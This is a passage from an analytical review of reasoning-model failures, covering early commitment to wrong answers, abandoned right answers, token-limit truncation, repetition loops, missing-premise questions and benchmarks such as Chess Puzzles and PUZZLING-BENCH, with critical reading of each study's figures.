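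The same thing happens on much longer tasks. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 submissions from AI agents given open scientific problems. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a limited check as proof of more than it covered, or had accepted a result despite contrary evidence. One agent relied on a checker that did not cover its whole plan. It trusted the same checker in every later review and never added the missing experiments.

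### How early the error sets in

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, and examines 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models. In these attempts, the model formed a wrong belief in the first steps and built more than four fifths of its reasoning on it. In 36 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution and then rejected it, usually after making up something that was not on the screen.

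The share of attempts with at least one made-up observation rose from 58% in the shortest quarter to 85% in the longest. The researchers conclude that long reasoning serves to defend the wrong belief rather than check it. That may be right, but a longer attempt also has more chances to include at least one made-up observation. The researchers also looked only at failed attempts, so their sample excludes cases where a model dropped a wrong belief and went on to pass.

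Some errors start early in the reasoning, and others start later. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the answer options at several points in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, the leading option changed at least once after the midpoint. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) looked for early commitment in token probabilities and found it in 14 combinations of model and benchmark, making it the study's most common kind of failure. In the clearest case, Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the early part of the reasoning trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did.

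A model can also favor the wrong answer before it writes anything. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' immediate answers with their answers after a full chain of thought and found that the reasoning often reproduced the original error. The "hypothesis lock-in" model in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same pattern. In these cases the written reasoning may help preserve the mistake but doesn't create it.

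In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model asked how to get to a car wash reasoned carefully and recommended walking, without ever working out how the car would get there. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, models committed to the wrong answer to such questions in 85–100% of runs, and thinking showed no benefit. An earlier limit of 1,024 tokens had made thinking seem to help, with wrong answers in 45–95% of runs depending on the condition, because 31 runs hit the limit before giving any answer.

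How often a model keeps an outdated answer varies greatly by model and task. *DERELAB* (2026) adds information during a conversation so that the correct answer changes. On one type of reasoning, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of these conversations and GPT-5 mini in 2%. On another type, GPT-5.1 kept it in only 5%. A model's commitment to a wrong answer also may not be visible in the text. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) studied models that fail to drop a mistaken hypothesis and found an explicit commitment to that hypothesis in only 7.5% of traces.

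In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer, whether right or wrong. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often switch from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. How much this happens depends on the task's difficulty, according to Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, which used probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to detect the answer before the model stated it. A large part of a long reasoning chain may therefore have no chance of correcting a wrong answer.

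### Recovering from an inserted error

Experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning suggest that reasoning models can recover from mistakes better than these findings imply. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models and cut them off at points between 10% and 90% of their length. At each cut they made one of seven changes, such as adding a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact, inserting random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, or paraphrasing the reasoning so far. The model then continued from its altered chain eight times, and it counted as robust on that problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

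Most models were close to perfect on most changes. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it returned to the equation in the problem. Even after five faulty steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models stayed above 99%. But a single faulty step made the reasoning 9–32% longer in eight models, and almost five times as long in Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

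Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, intervened more directly. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the correct answer was some other number. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually gave the planted number. Letting it continue reasoning raised its accuracy to 93.6%, close to the 94.4% it reached without the planted sentence.

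However, an inserted error is much easier for a model to deal with than its own, for at least three reasons. First, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, whereas a model that misreads the tank problem may not be able to solve it.

Second, the reasoning before the cut was correct and, except in the paraphrasing test, stayed in place. A false step therefore contradicted the text around it, and the model could find the contradiction by comparing the two. In the tank example, however, every line follows from the misreading, and only the question itself contradicts it.

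The third reason is that another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote the faulty steps, and the change of style may itself trigger doubt. Expressions of doubt became more common even after the researchers inserted a correct step. One model followed such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct". A model's own mistake is in the same style as the rest of its writing and, since the model generated it, was probably a likely continuation of the text.

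The paraphrasing test supports this explanation. It kept the content of the reasoning but removed much of the hedging. Doubtful sentences fell to about half their normal frequency, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any inserted error. Adding the word "Wait" after a change had mixed effects. On logic problems, it raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points when the researchers had replaced an early step with the start of an unrelated chain of thought, but by only 0.9 points when they had added an early faulty step. (There was less room to improve after a faulty step, since models already did well there.)

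Reasoning models are also fairly good at finding mistakes in other models' work. When von Recum and colleagues asked models to locate the first error in a written chain, o3 succeeded on 82.7% of logical deductions, about twice GPT-4's 40.7%, and on 64.3% of word-sorting problems. Evidence on their own mistakes is less encouraging. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the state of the reasoning through number games, logic puzzles and planning problems. When a model committed to an answer that contradicted its own working and later revised it, a failed check came before the revision in only 7% of cases. *AhaPro* (2026) cites older work in which models did poorly at correcting themselves without outside feedback, but did better when told where the error was.

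### Leaving a right answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens by testing successive prefixes of a trace, meaning its first line, its first two lines and so on. The method has four steps:

1. The model generates a complete chain of thought, and software splits it at the line breaks.
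2. After each prefix, starting with an empty one, the software adds "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and opens an answer box.
3. The model fills in the box, and a second model extracts the answer.
4. If some prefix gives the right answer but the complete chain ends in a wrong one, the researchers count the run as "harmful overthinking".

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a Qwen3 model reached the right answer at some point in 77.9% of runs but finished with it in 55.8%, so it lost the right answer in 22.1% of runs. On the 2025 AIME, it lost the right answer in 33.3% of runs. Five models that reason about images lost right answers at rates from about 4% to over 20%, depending on the benchmark.

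An AI judge sorted 4,842 of the image models' losses by cause. Most came from faulty logic or a new misreading of the image, and arithmetic was not the main cause for any model on any benchmark. In one case, a model correctly counted six bricks, then made up a detail about the right side of the image and changed its answer to five.

These rates probably exaggerate the problem. A GPQA question has four options, and the Qwen3 chains averaged about 125 lines, each giving the model another chance to guess the right option. As with pass@k, one right answer among many is enough to count, which is a generous standard even though the guesses in a chain are far from independent. Caldarella and colleagues reply that losses were more common on questions without options, where a lucky guess is less likely. This is a fair point, but those questions may also be harder in other ways. The AIME figures seem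 to come from very few questions, since Qwen3's percentages are all consistent with a sample of 12.

A forced answer can also be wrong even when the model could work out the right one. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, let models continue freely from early prefixes, and in many cases the models reached the right answer. In 42% of those cases, the models failed when they had to answer immediately from the same prefix.

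Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test and found much smaller losses. They asked the small DeepSeek model for an answer every 512 tokens on MATH-500 problems. In 379 chains, it gave a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens. They generated four new continuations from the first right answer in each of these chains. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the right answer in 348 of the 379 cases, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

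Problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the large gap between the two studies, because Zhou and colleagues found that the same model lost early right answers in only 3.8% of runs on OlympiadBench, a harder set on which it finished with the right answer less than half the time. The most likely explanation is that they asked for an answer at far fewer points, on problems where lucky guesses are rare. Their models were also small, and most runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens. On the kind of mathematics they tested, models do seem to abandon right answers, but rarely. Even a perfect stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

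Their study also bears on whether long thinking causes errors. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the chains still running at each length, and the curve tends to fall. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, it fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Zhou and colleagues split the change in two:

$$-4.4 = \underbrace{+20.0}_{\text{answers changing within chains}} \; \underbrace{-\,24.4}_{\text{chains finishing and dropping out}}$$

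The curve fell even though the chains that kept running were getting better, because chains on easy problems finished early, usually with right answers, leaving the harder problems. Caldarella and colleagues report that a model's chance of still being right falls to about 20% some 100 steps after it first reaches the right answer. That decline may partly have the same cause.

### Self-correction and doubt

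Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are weak signs of a correct answer, even though they make reasoning look careful. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary models, from the same families where possible, using 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled the behaviours in each trace. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models corrected themselves in 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models, and admitted uncertainty in 25–85%, compared with 4–28%.

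The researchers then calculated what they call the lift of each behaviour *b*, which is how much more often answers are right when the behaviour is present:

$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ present}) - P(\text{correct} \mid b \text{ absent})$$

| Behaviour | Lift, text models (points) | Lift, image models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +72.2 |
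| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Testing alternative hypotheses | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Admitting uncertainty | −13.9 | −16.1 |

Training for reasoning had made the behaviours with the lowest lift more common. Well-calibrated confidence had one of the highest lifts, but it was no more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

The first row may be unreliable. GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to label a model's confidence as justified when the model was right. Among text models, 99.6% of the traces with this label had correct answers, which is suspiciously high. The label for admitting uncertainty is less open to this problem because the judge only has to find an expression of doubt.

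Hard questions could explain the negative figures, since they produce both doubt and wrong answers. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore generated eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems with one small Qwen model and compared traces of the same problem. In thinking mode, admitting uncertainty then made almost no difference, but traces with self-correction were right 27 points more often. Among traces from the main study in which the judge had found a failure, those with self-correction were 39 points more likely to end up right. Self-correction seems valuable when a model has made an error, but its overall lift is modest, partly because traces with self-correction usually contain an error in the first place.

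Doubt helped in the experiments where researchers had inserted an error nearby, but in ordinary reasoning it may just mean that the model is struggling. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 traces from a small Nemotron model on AIME problems and found more unproductive self-reflection in wrong traces than in right ones of similar length. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models find the best explanation for a set of observations, found more doubt and backtracking around the middle of wrong chains. But unresolved contradictions were already more common in those chains from the first steps, so the reasoning had often gone wrong before the doubt appeared.

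### Errors that more thinking can and can't repair

Further reasoning is good for fixing slips and finding missed cases. If the model had read the tank problem correctly but written 90 − 22.5 = 68.5, repeating the subtraction would probably have exposed the mistake. A model that gives 3 as the only solution of *x*² = 9 can find −3 by going through the possibilities again. In both examples the model has all the information it needs, and the second attempt doesn't depend on the first result.

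Losing track of the state of a problem is harder to repair. A model that has to follow 100 swaps of objects between boxes, and gets each swap right 99% of the time, will finish without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A second pass has the same odds, and if the two passes disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is right. The model can recover if it wrote down the position after every swap and finds the step where the passes first differ. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) traces such failures to limits on how much a model can attend to at once, while other researchers point to errors that accumulate step by step. Under either explanation, a longer chain of reasoning can make the problem worse.

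If a model misreads a problem, no amount of checking that starts from the misreading will correct it. *ARBOR* found a misread clue or starting position in about four fifths of the wrong traces whose reasoning otherwise looked sound. Misreadings were just as common in other wrong traces, so they don't always decide the outcome. Extra thinking can still fix the error if the model uses it to reread the question. Wrongly extracted facts can persist in the same way. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that longer traces create more opportunities for both errors and corrections, but reports worse results when a trace contains wrongly extracted facts.

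Further reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks and cannot derive. The model can work out the area of a rectangular field from the lengths of its sides, but not who owned the field in 1850. It has to look that up, get it from someone or admit that it doesn't have the answer.

A model can also lack the habit of judging whether evidence is plausible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B weigh sources. All four gave more credit to a source that described its methods in the right style, but about the same credit whether its numbers were plausible or spurious. Turning on thinking did not correct this in any of them.

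## Runs that never settle on an answer

On hard problems, a small reasoning model can lose most of its marks by reaching the token limit without an answer rather than by giving a wrong one. Raising the limit lets many of these runs finish, but few of those that finish are right.

### Finished and unfinished runs

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They gave it 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and a limit of 10,000 tokens. In one set of runs, the model finished on 62.0% of the problems. It was right on 90.3% of those and on 6.6% of the rest, so 71 of its 83 errors came from unfinished runs. (An unfinished run can still score if the software finds a phrase such as "the answer is" in its text.)

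That set was a repeat of an earlier one, which gave somewhat different figures:

| | Earlier set | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 56.5% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy of finished runs | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy of unfinished runs | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 59.5% | 58.5% |

The researchers attribute the differences to sampling variability, but both sets used the same 200 problems and greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Tiny rounding differences may be the cause, since one changed token can change the rest of a long chain. In both sets, the gap between finished and unfinished runs is far larger than the differences between the sets.

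Problem difficulty could again explain the gap. The researchers checked this using problem numbers, since AIME problems tend to get harder from 1 to 15. A problem's number explained less than 19% of the variation in whether a run finished. On problems 1 to 5, finished runs were right 95.5% of the time and unfinished ones 18.2%. On problems 11 to 15, all 18 finished runs were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. The figures by difficulty don't quite add up to the totals of either set. Problems with similar numbers can also differ a lot in difficulty, and the model tried each problem only once per set, so the researchers couldn't compare a finished run with an unfinished one on the same problem. Finishing clearly predicts a right answer here, but it's unclear how much of that is due to difficulty.

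The researchers also tried to predict early which runs would finish. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity after 150 tokens, and the best of the model's 28 layers gave an AUROC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results and counted any score below 0.5 as if it were the same distance above. Simple statistics such as repeated phrases did slightly worse on average.

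Oladri and colleagues acknowledge that, with a 10,000-token limit, they cannot tell a run that would never settle from one that needs more tokens. They also note that DeepSeek advises against greedy decoding because it can cause repetition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) looked at the same model's failed chains on the 2025 AIME and counted a loop whenever the model kept restarting from a step it had already rejected. It found loops in 52% of the failures with greedy decoding and 38% with random sampling, so many of the failures did not involve loops.

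### Finishing as a signal of correctness

Overall accuracy in the repeat set was 58.5%. A model that stated 58.5% confidence on every problem would be calibrated on average but would give no hint of which answers were right. Suppose instead that it stated 90% whenever it finished and 7% when it hit the limit and had to give a forced final answer. On these 200 problems it would still be almost perfectly calibrated, and its confidence would now be informative:

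| Stated confidence | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 58.5% on every problem | 0.243 | 0.50 |
| 90% if finished, 7% if not | 0.078 | 0.91 |

The improvement requires no insight into the mathematics. The software running the model already knows whether the run finished.

The rule also works on newer problems. Oladri and colleagues ran the model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training data ended. It finished on 11 and got them all right, but got none of the other 19. Accuracy fell to 36.7%, so a constant confidence of 58.5% would have been 22 points too high, while the two-level rule would have given an average confidence of 37.4%. The researchers conclude that memorised answers can't be the main reason finished runs are usually right. They also suspect that memorisation explains the few right answers in unfinished runs on older problems, but the evidence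 is weak, because even if each unfinished run had a 6.6% chance of being right, all 19 would be wrong 27% of the time.

For stronger models on easier problems, whether a response finishes is almost no guide to whether it is right. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 responses to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems from each of three models. Nemotron Nano 9B reached the 65,536-token limit in only 9 of its 15,000 responses, but 580 were scored as wrong. Length was a better guide, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89. The median wrong answer took 9,924 tokens and the median right one 1,833. *Know When to Stop* reports a sharper split for a smaller Nemotron model on hard problems, with 88% accuracy for responses under 2,000 tokens and 0.6% for those between 10,000 and 25,000. These figures pool many problems, so length partly reflects difficulty.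 That doesn't make length less useful for deciding which answers to trust, but it means that cutting responses short wouldn't make them right.

### What a higher limit recovers

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) mainly study models with some of their weights removed, but they also tested the ordinary DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave it four attempts at each 2025 AIME problem, with random sampling and a limit of 16,384 tokens per attempt. Of the 120 runs, 24 hit the limit. When the researchers let those runs continue up to 65,536 tokens, 20 finished, none correctly. A 14-billion-parameter version had 15 unfinished runs, all of which finished under the higher limit, two of them correctly.

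Most of these runs did finish when given more tokens, but with wrong answers, so at a higher limit, finishing is weaker evidence that an answer is right. At 16,384 tokens, 51 of the 7B model's 96 finished runs were right (53.1%), compared with 51 of 116 (44.0%) at 65,536 tokens. Putting 90% confidence on every finished run, based on the 10,000-token experiment, would have been overconfident by 37 points at the lower limit and 46 at the higher one. The runs that finish under a low limit are mostly on problems the model can solve quickly. The right confidence for a finished run therefore depends on the limit, and probably on the decoding method too.

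Chen's data show how quickly the gains from a higher limit can shrink. He cut the saved responses at lower limits and counted the right answers that this removed. Read in the other direction, his figures give the gain from each doubling:

| Limit raised | Right answers gained, Nemotron Nano 9B | Right answers gained, Nemotron Super 49B |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 to 16,384 | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| 16,384 to 32,768 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
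| 32,768 to 65,536 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Across all three models, 31 of 45,000 responses reached the 65,536-token limit. Even if a higher limit had made all of them correct, overall accuracy would have risen by only 0.07 points. In 25 of the 31, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repetition, and in four of those a single token was repeated. These few responses took a long time, though. Llama-3.3-70B, the study's only non-reasoning model, completed its first 14,989 requests in 31 minutes and needed another 40 minutes for the last 11.

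Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B five attempts at each of 100 difficult programming problems, with a limit of 250,000 tokens. They also cut the same outputs at 128,000 tokens and rescored them. The higher limit raised the score from 66.8% to 70.0% and reduced the number of runs that hit the limit from 150 to 124 out of 500. Because both scores come from the same outputs, the 3.2-point gain can't come from chance differences between two sets of runs. But about a quarter of the runs still hit the higher limit, which is close to the most text the model can handle at once.

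Splitting the work into shorter calls helped much more. When the same model wrote a plan and notes to files and began each step in a fresh context, it scored 92.4% with a limit of 128,000 tokens per call. This used about two and a half times as many output tokens as the single calls cut off at 128,000 tokens. The model also received the results of public tests on most of the problems, so the gain didn't come only from the fresh starts.

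### Repetition loops

Small models that learn from larger ones are especially prone to loops. On AIME problems with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation based on what the student fails to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back over an earlier step 30% of the time. The student learns to go back, which is easy, but can't tell the right next step from four other plausible ones. Training then leads it to spread the 70% over all five, at 14% each, while going back keeps its 30%. In general, if the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and the student confuses $n$ possible steps, each of them gets

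$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

Under greedy decoding, the student therefore goes back every time, even though its teacher would usually have moved on. Looping should be more common on harder problems because more of their steps look alike, and OpenThinker3-1.5B did loop on 51% of the hardest AIME problems, compared with 13% of the easiest.

Random sampling breaks most loops, since the student sometimes picks one of the other steps. But it doesn't teach the student which step is right, and the student's responses remain much longer than its teacher's. Pipis and colleagues also describe loops with a different cause, in which the model moves forward but makes the same mistake each time. On one problem about divisibility by 22, the model made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again several times.

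Once a model enters a loop, it rarely escapes. According to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), the chance of escape at each repetition can be close to zero. If that chance is $e$, the model has a probability of $(1-e)^k$ of still being in the loop after $k$ repetitions. In one of Gao and colleagues' programming runs, Qwen3.8-27B repeated a single phrase about swapping letters 7,743 times. A loop would have an even chance of lasting that long if $e$ were about one in 11,000. At that rate, the run would have only an even chance of escaping within another 7,743 repetitions, and it would still have to find the right answer afterwards.

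Software can discourage loops by lowering the probability of any token that would extend a repetition, but careful reasoning also involves repetition, such as copying out an equation. DRY, a common penalty of this kind, lowered reasoning accuracy by up to 14.2 points. A variant based on the number of repetitions rather than their length preserved accuracy, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs, such as lists and code, reached the length limit.

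Loops may be easier to predict shortly before they begin than at the start of a run. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found that a burst of reflective sentences typically precedes a loop and shifts the model's internal activity, and the researchers used that shift to predict the loop. Oladri and colleagues' weak probe looked only at the first 300 tokens, when most runs that later fail may still be going well.

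Often nobody can tell whether an unfinished run was looping, because its reasoning isn't available. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports 942 unfinished runs by DeepSeek models on clinical cases, of which only 14 left any visible text. All 14 were coherent analyses that broke off mid-sentence, though the paper warns that they aren't representative. It argues that the runs can't simply have needed more tokens, partly because the answers are short. That reason is weak, since an AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits and can still take thousands of tokens to find.

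### Right answers inside unfinished traces

In an unfinished run, the model may have reached the right answer and kept going. Nguyen and colleagues studied this in pruned models, which have some of their weights set to zero to reduce the compute needed to run them. They removed 60% of the weights in the targeted layers of two DeepSeek models and searched their unfinished traces on MATH-500 for stated answers, such as those following "thus the answer". The right answer appeared in 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished traces and 39.2% of the 14B model's, typically after only about 2,000 of the 16,384 tokens. The models then kept reconsidering the answer or got stuck in a loop.

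These models could still detect a good place to stop. When the researchers gave the pruned 7B model the original model's reasoning up to the point where the original had ended it, the pruned model assigned the closing marker a probability above 92%. When it wrote its own reasoning, it failed to reach such a point more often than the original did. On the 2025 AIME, 68 of its 120 runs hit the token limit, compared with 24 of the original's. Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens let only 10 of the 68 finish, all with wrong answers.

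Finding a correct answer in an unfinished run afterwards is easier than getting the model to give it. The pruned 14B model left about a fifth of its MATH-500 runs unfinished, and 39.2% of those contained the right answer, so extracting every one would have added about 8 points to its accuracy. Forcing the model to answer after a fixed amount of thinking raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 70.8%. Shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with finishing raised it to 72.5%.

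Pruned models may be a poor guide to ordinary ones, because pruning damages the ability to stop. The researchers gave both kinds of model the beginning of a solution that already contained enough to identify the answer. On AIME problems, the ordinary 7B model followed one repetitive paragraph with another in 3% of cases, compared with about 30% for the pruned versions. Pruned models therefore fail to stop even on problems that the original could solve, where a right answer is most likely. An ordinary model's unfinished runs are mostly on problems that are too hard for it. Consistent with this, the 20 ordinary runs that finished when given more room all gave wrong answers, although they were on harder problems than MATH-500. The study also covers only mathematics and programming, and only models of up to 14 billion parameters that had learned from existing chains of thought.

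Yet an unpruned medical model gave a similar figure. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 4 31B to diagnose mothers and children, and tested it on 434 cases with a limit of 3,000 tokens per case. It produced no usable answer in 94 cases. In 75 of those, its reasoning already stated a diagnosis, and 41 of these diagnoses were right, or 44% of the 94 cases. When the researchers made the model answer, in 67 of the 75 cases it gave the diagnosis it had already stated.

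The cases come in related pairs with different diagnoses, and the main score counts a pair only if the model gets both right. Reading off the stated diagnoses raised this score from 45.2% to 59.4%, and making the model answer raised it to 63.6%. The model scored 53.5% with thinking switched off, so thinking was helping, although the unfinished runs had made it look harmful. Extra tokens alone helped less as the limit rose. Of the 133 cases without an answer at 1,000 tokens, 31 had one by 2,000, but only 8 of the remaining 102 had one by 3,000. Like the figures from pruned models, the 44% is not a general rate, because 3,000 tokens is a low limit and a model can name a diagnosis early as a hunch.

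### Questions with a missing premise

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out information needed to solve them. If James runs three sprints three times a week, for example, nobody can work out how many metres he runs without knowing the length of a sprint. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary fact from 582 GSM8K questions and compared models' responses to the incomplete and complete versions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the incomplete questions and 1,226 on the complete ones, while GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, wrote about 200 on both. DeepSeek-R1 asked for the missing fact, or pointed out the gap and declined to answer, on only 16.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 46.9% for GPT-4o.

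DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable in 95.5% of its responses, on average at the second step, but then kept looking for an interpretation that would give a number. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it generated reasoning for several minutes and answered 2. OpenAI's o1 handled the incomplete questions better, at 55.7%, so the weakness wasn't universal among reasoning models of early 2025.

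When a question leaves out a fact needed to answer it, a finished run is no sign of a correct answer. If the model gives a definite number, it has made something up. A good response asks for the missing fact or says what the answer depends on. A system that assigned 90% confidence to every finished run would also assign it to the invented numbers.

Training seems largely responsible. When Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, its average response to incomplete GSM8K questions grew from 262 to 2,447 tokens, and the share of responses in which it declined to answer or asked for more information fell from 34.0% to 5.2%. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-8B only on answerable problems and rewarded right answers. In scoring responses to incomplete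 questions, they gave most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for a conditional answer or a refusal, and least for an invented number. The training lowered the model's score from 22.81 to 8.66.

When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the reward favoured asking, the score rose to 51.73. The model had an advantage on this test because the training reward uses the same categories, but it also scored far higher on two sets of unanswerable questions from other researchers. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics was slightly lower than after training on answerable problems alone, at 91.5% versus 93.9% on GSM8K and 64.2% versus 64.6% on the 2024 AIME.

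Such training can also shorten reasoning on questions that do have an answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), two models trained on incomplete questions wrote shorter responses to hard mathematics problems, with less unproductive hesitation. The share of problems they solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to 77.8% for a DeepSeek model. Those gains are too small to mean much, but neither model solved fewer problems.

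## Wrong and illegal answers without an effective token limit

Truncation can't explain a wrong answer that a model settles on in an uncapped run. Few researchers have deliberately tested models without a cap, so most of the evidence comes from runs with very large token budgets, a limit that the software failed to enforce, and a 2025 dispute over four kinds of puzzle.

### Reruns of failed puzzles

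The most direct test would be to rerun the puzzles on which a model ran out of tokens, this time with no limit. A full report would include the number of runs, their lengths, how many ended in right, wrong and illegal answers, and the model's stated confidence in each. A brief search found no published test of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test by raising the limit on unfinished AIME runs. Most of those runs then ended in wrong answers, but the models were small and still had a limit.

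There are also some reruns of puzzles that ran out of time. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PUZZLING-BENCH*, gave nine models 255 puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles to which they already know the answer. The software stopped any call after 600 seconds, and the scores left out puzzles without an answer. Reruns later recovered 12 missing answers from Kimi K3 and 26 from Grok 4.7, and the accuracy of both models fell. The published percentages and the number of missing answers imply these counts:

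| | Right before the reruns | Right after the reruns | Right among the recovered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 141 of 217 (65.0%) | 144 of 229 (62.9%) | 3 of 12 |
| Grok 4.7 | 115 of 209 (55.0%) | 119 of 235 (50.6%) | 4 of 26 |

The two models were right on 18% of the recovered puzzles, compared with 60% of the others. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models time out on the puzzles that are hardest for them, so leaving those puzzles out overstates slow models' accuracy. The reruns are weaker evidence about unlimited thinking, because Sharma and colleagues don't mention lifting the time limit and some missing answers may have had other causes, such as an empty reply. Nobody asked the models how confident they were, either.

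### A million tokens for one chess move

*Chess Puzzles* (2025) has one of the largest token budgets of any test with a short answer. The benchmark comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and consists of 100 chess positions, each with a single best move. To create the positions, a program plays six random moves for each side, and the chess engine Stockfish continues the game at a randomly chosen strength. The program then uses Stockfish at full strength to find positions where the weaker version missed the only best move. It discards positions where that move is one of the most obvious captures.

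The model receives the position as text and has up to 1,000,000 output tokens to name the move by its starting and ending squares, such as b1c3. Only an exact match with the answer key counts. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two got 75% right. The three who reported spending more than three minutes per puzzle scored lower.

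A large budget doesn't by itself prevent truncation. Most current models can generate only about 128,000 tokens in one response, and the original version of the benchmark counted a response that hit this limit as no answer. In October 2026 Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, gave Chess Puzzles its "Verified" verdict but found that several Claude configurations often used up their budgets without submitting a move. It recommended reporting these failures separately from wrong answers. It also found that budgets varied between runs recorded under the same version.

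Epoch AI released version 2 that month and re-ran every model it could. If a response reaches the model's own limit, the software now prompts the model to continue and shows it how many tokens remain. A model that uses its whole budget must submit a move immediately, at its lowest reasoning effort. Scores were broadly similar to version 1's, although the two versions aren't exactly comparable.

These forced final answers fill gaps in the results, but they aren't the moves the models would have chosen with more time. A model may have worked out most of a solution and still fail to state it on demand, as Wang and Zhu found when they forced answers from early in a chain of thought. Epoch AI marks every forced answer in its records, so they can be scored separately. As of early December 2026, its public log viewer covers only version 1, so outsiders can't yet do this for the new runs.

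### Errors under a limit that didn't work

Sharma and colleagues meant to cap each reply at 4,096 tokens, but the software connecting them to the models recorded the cap without enforcing it, so the benchmark ran without a token limit. Depending on the model, between 7% and 63% of replies exceeded 4,096 tokens.

All nine models still made many errors. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 74.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 28.3%. Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also had no limit on their thinking, and together they answered 725 puzzles and got 388 wrong. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 averaged about 8,000 tokens per puzzle, so they usually answered long before they would have reached any ordinary limit.

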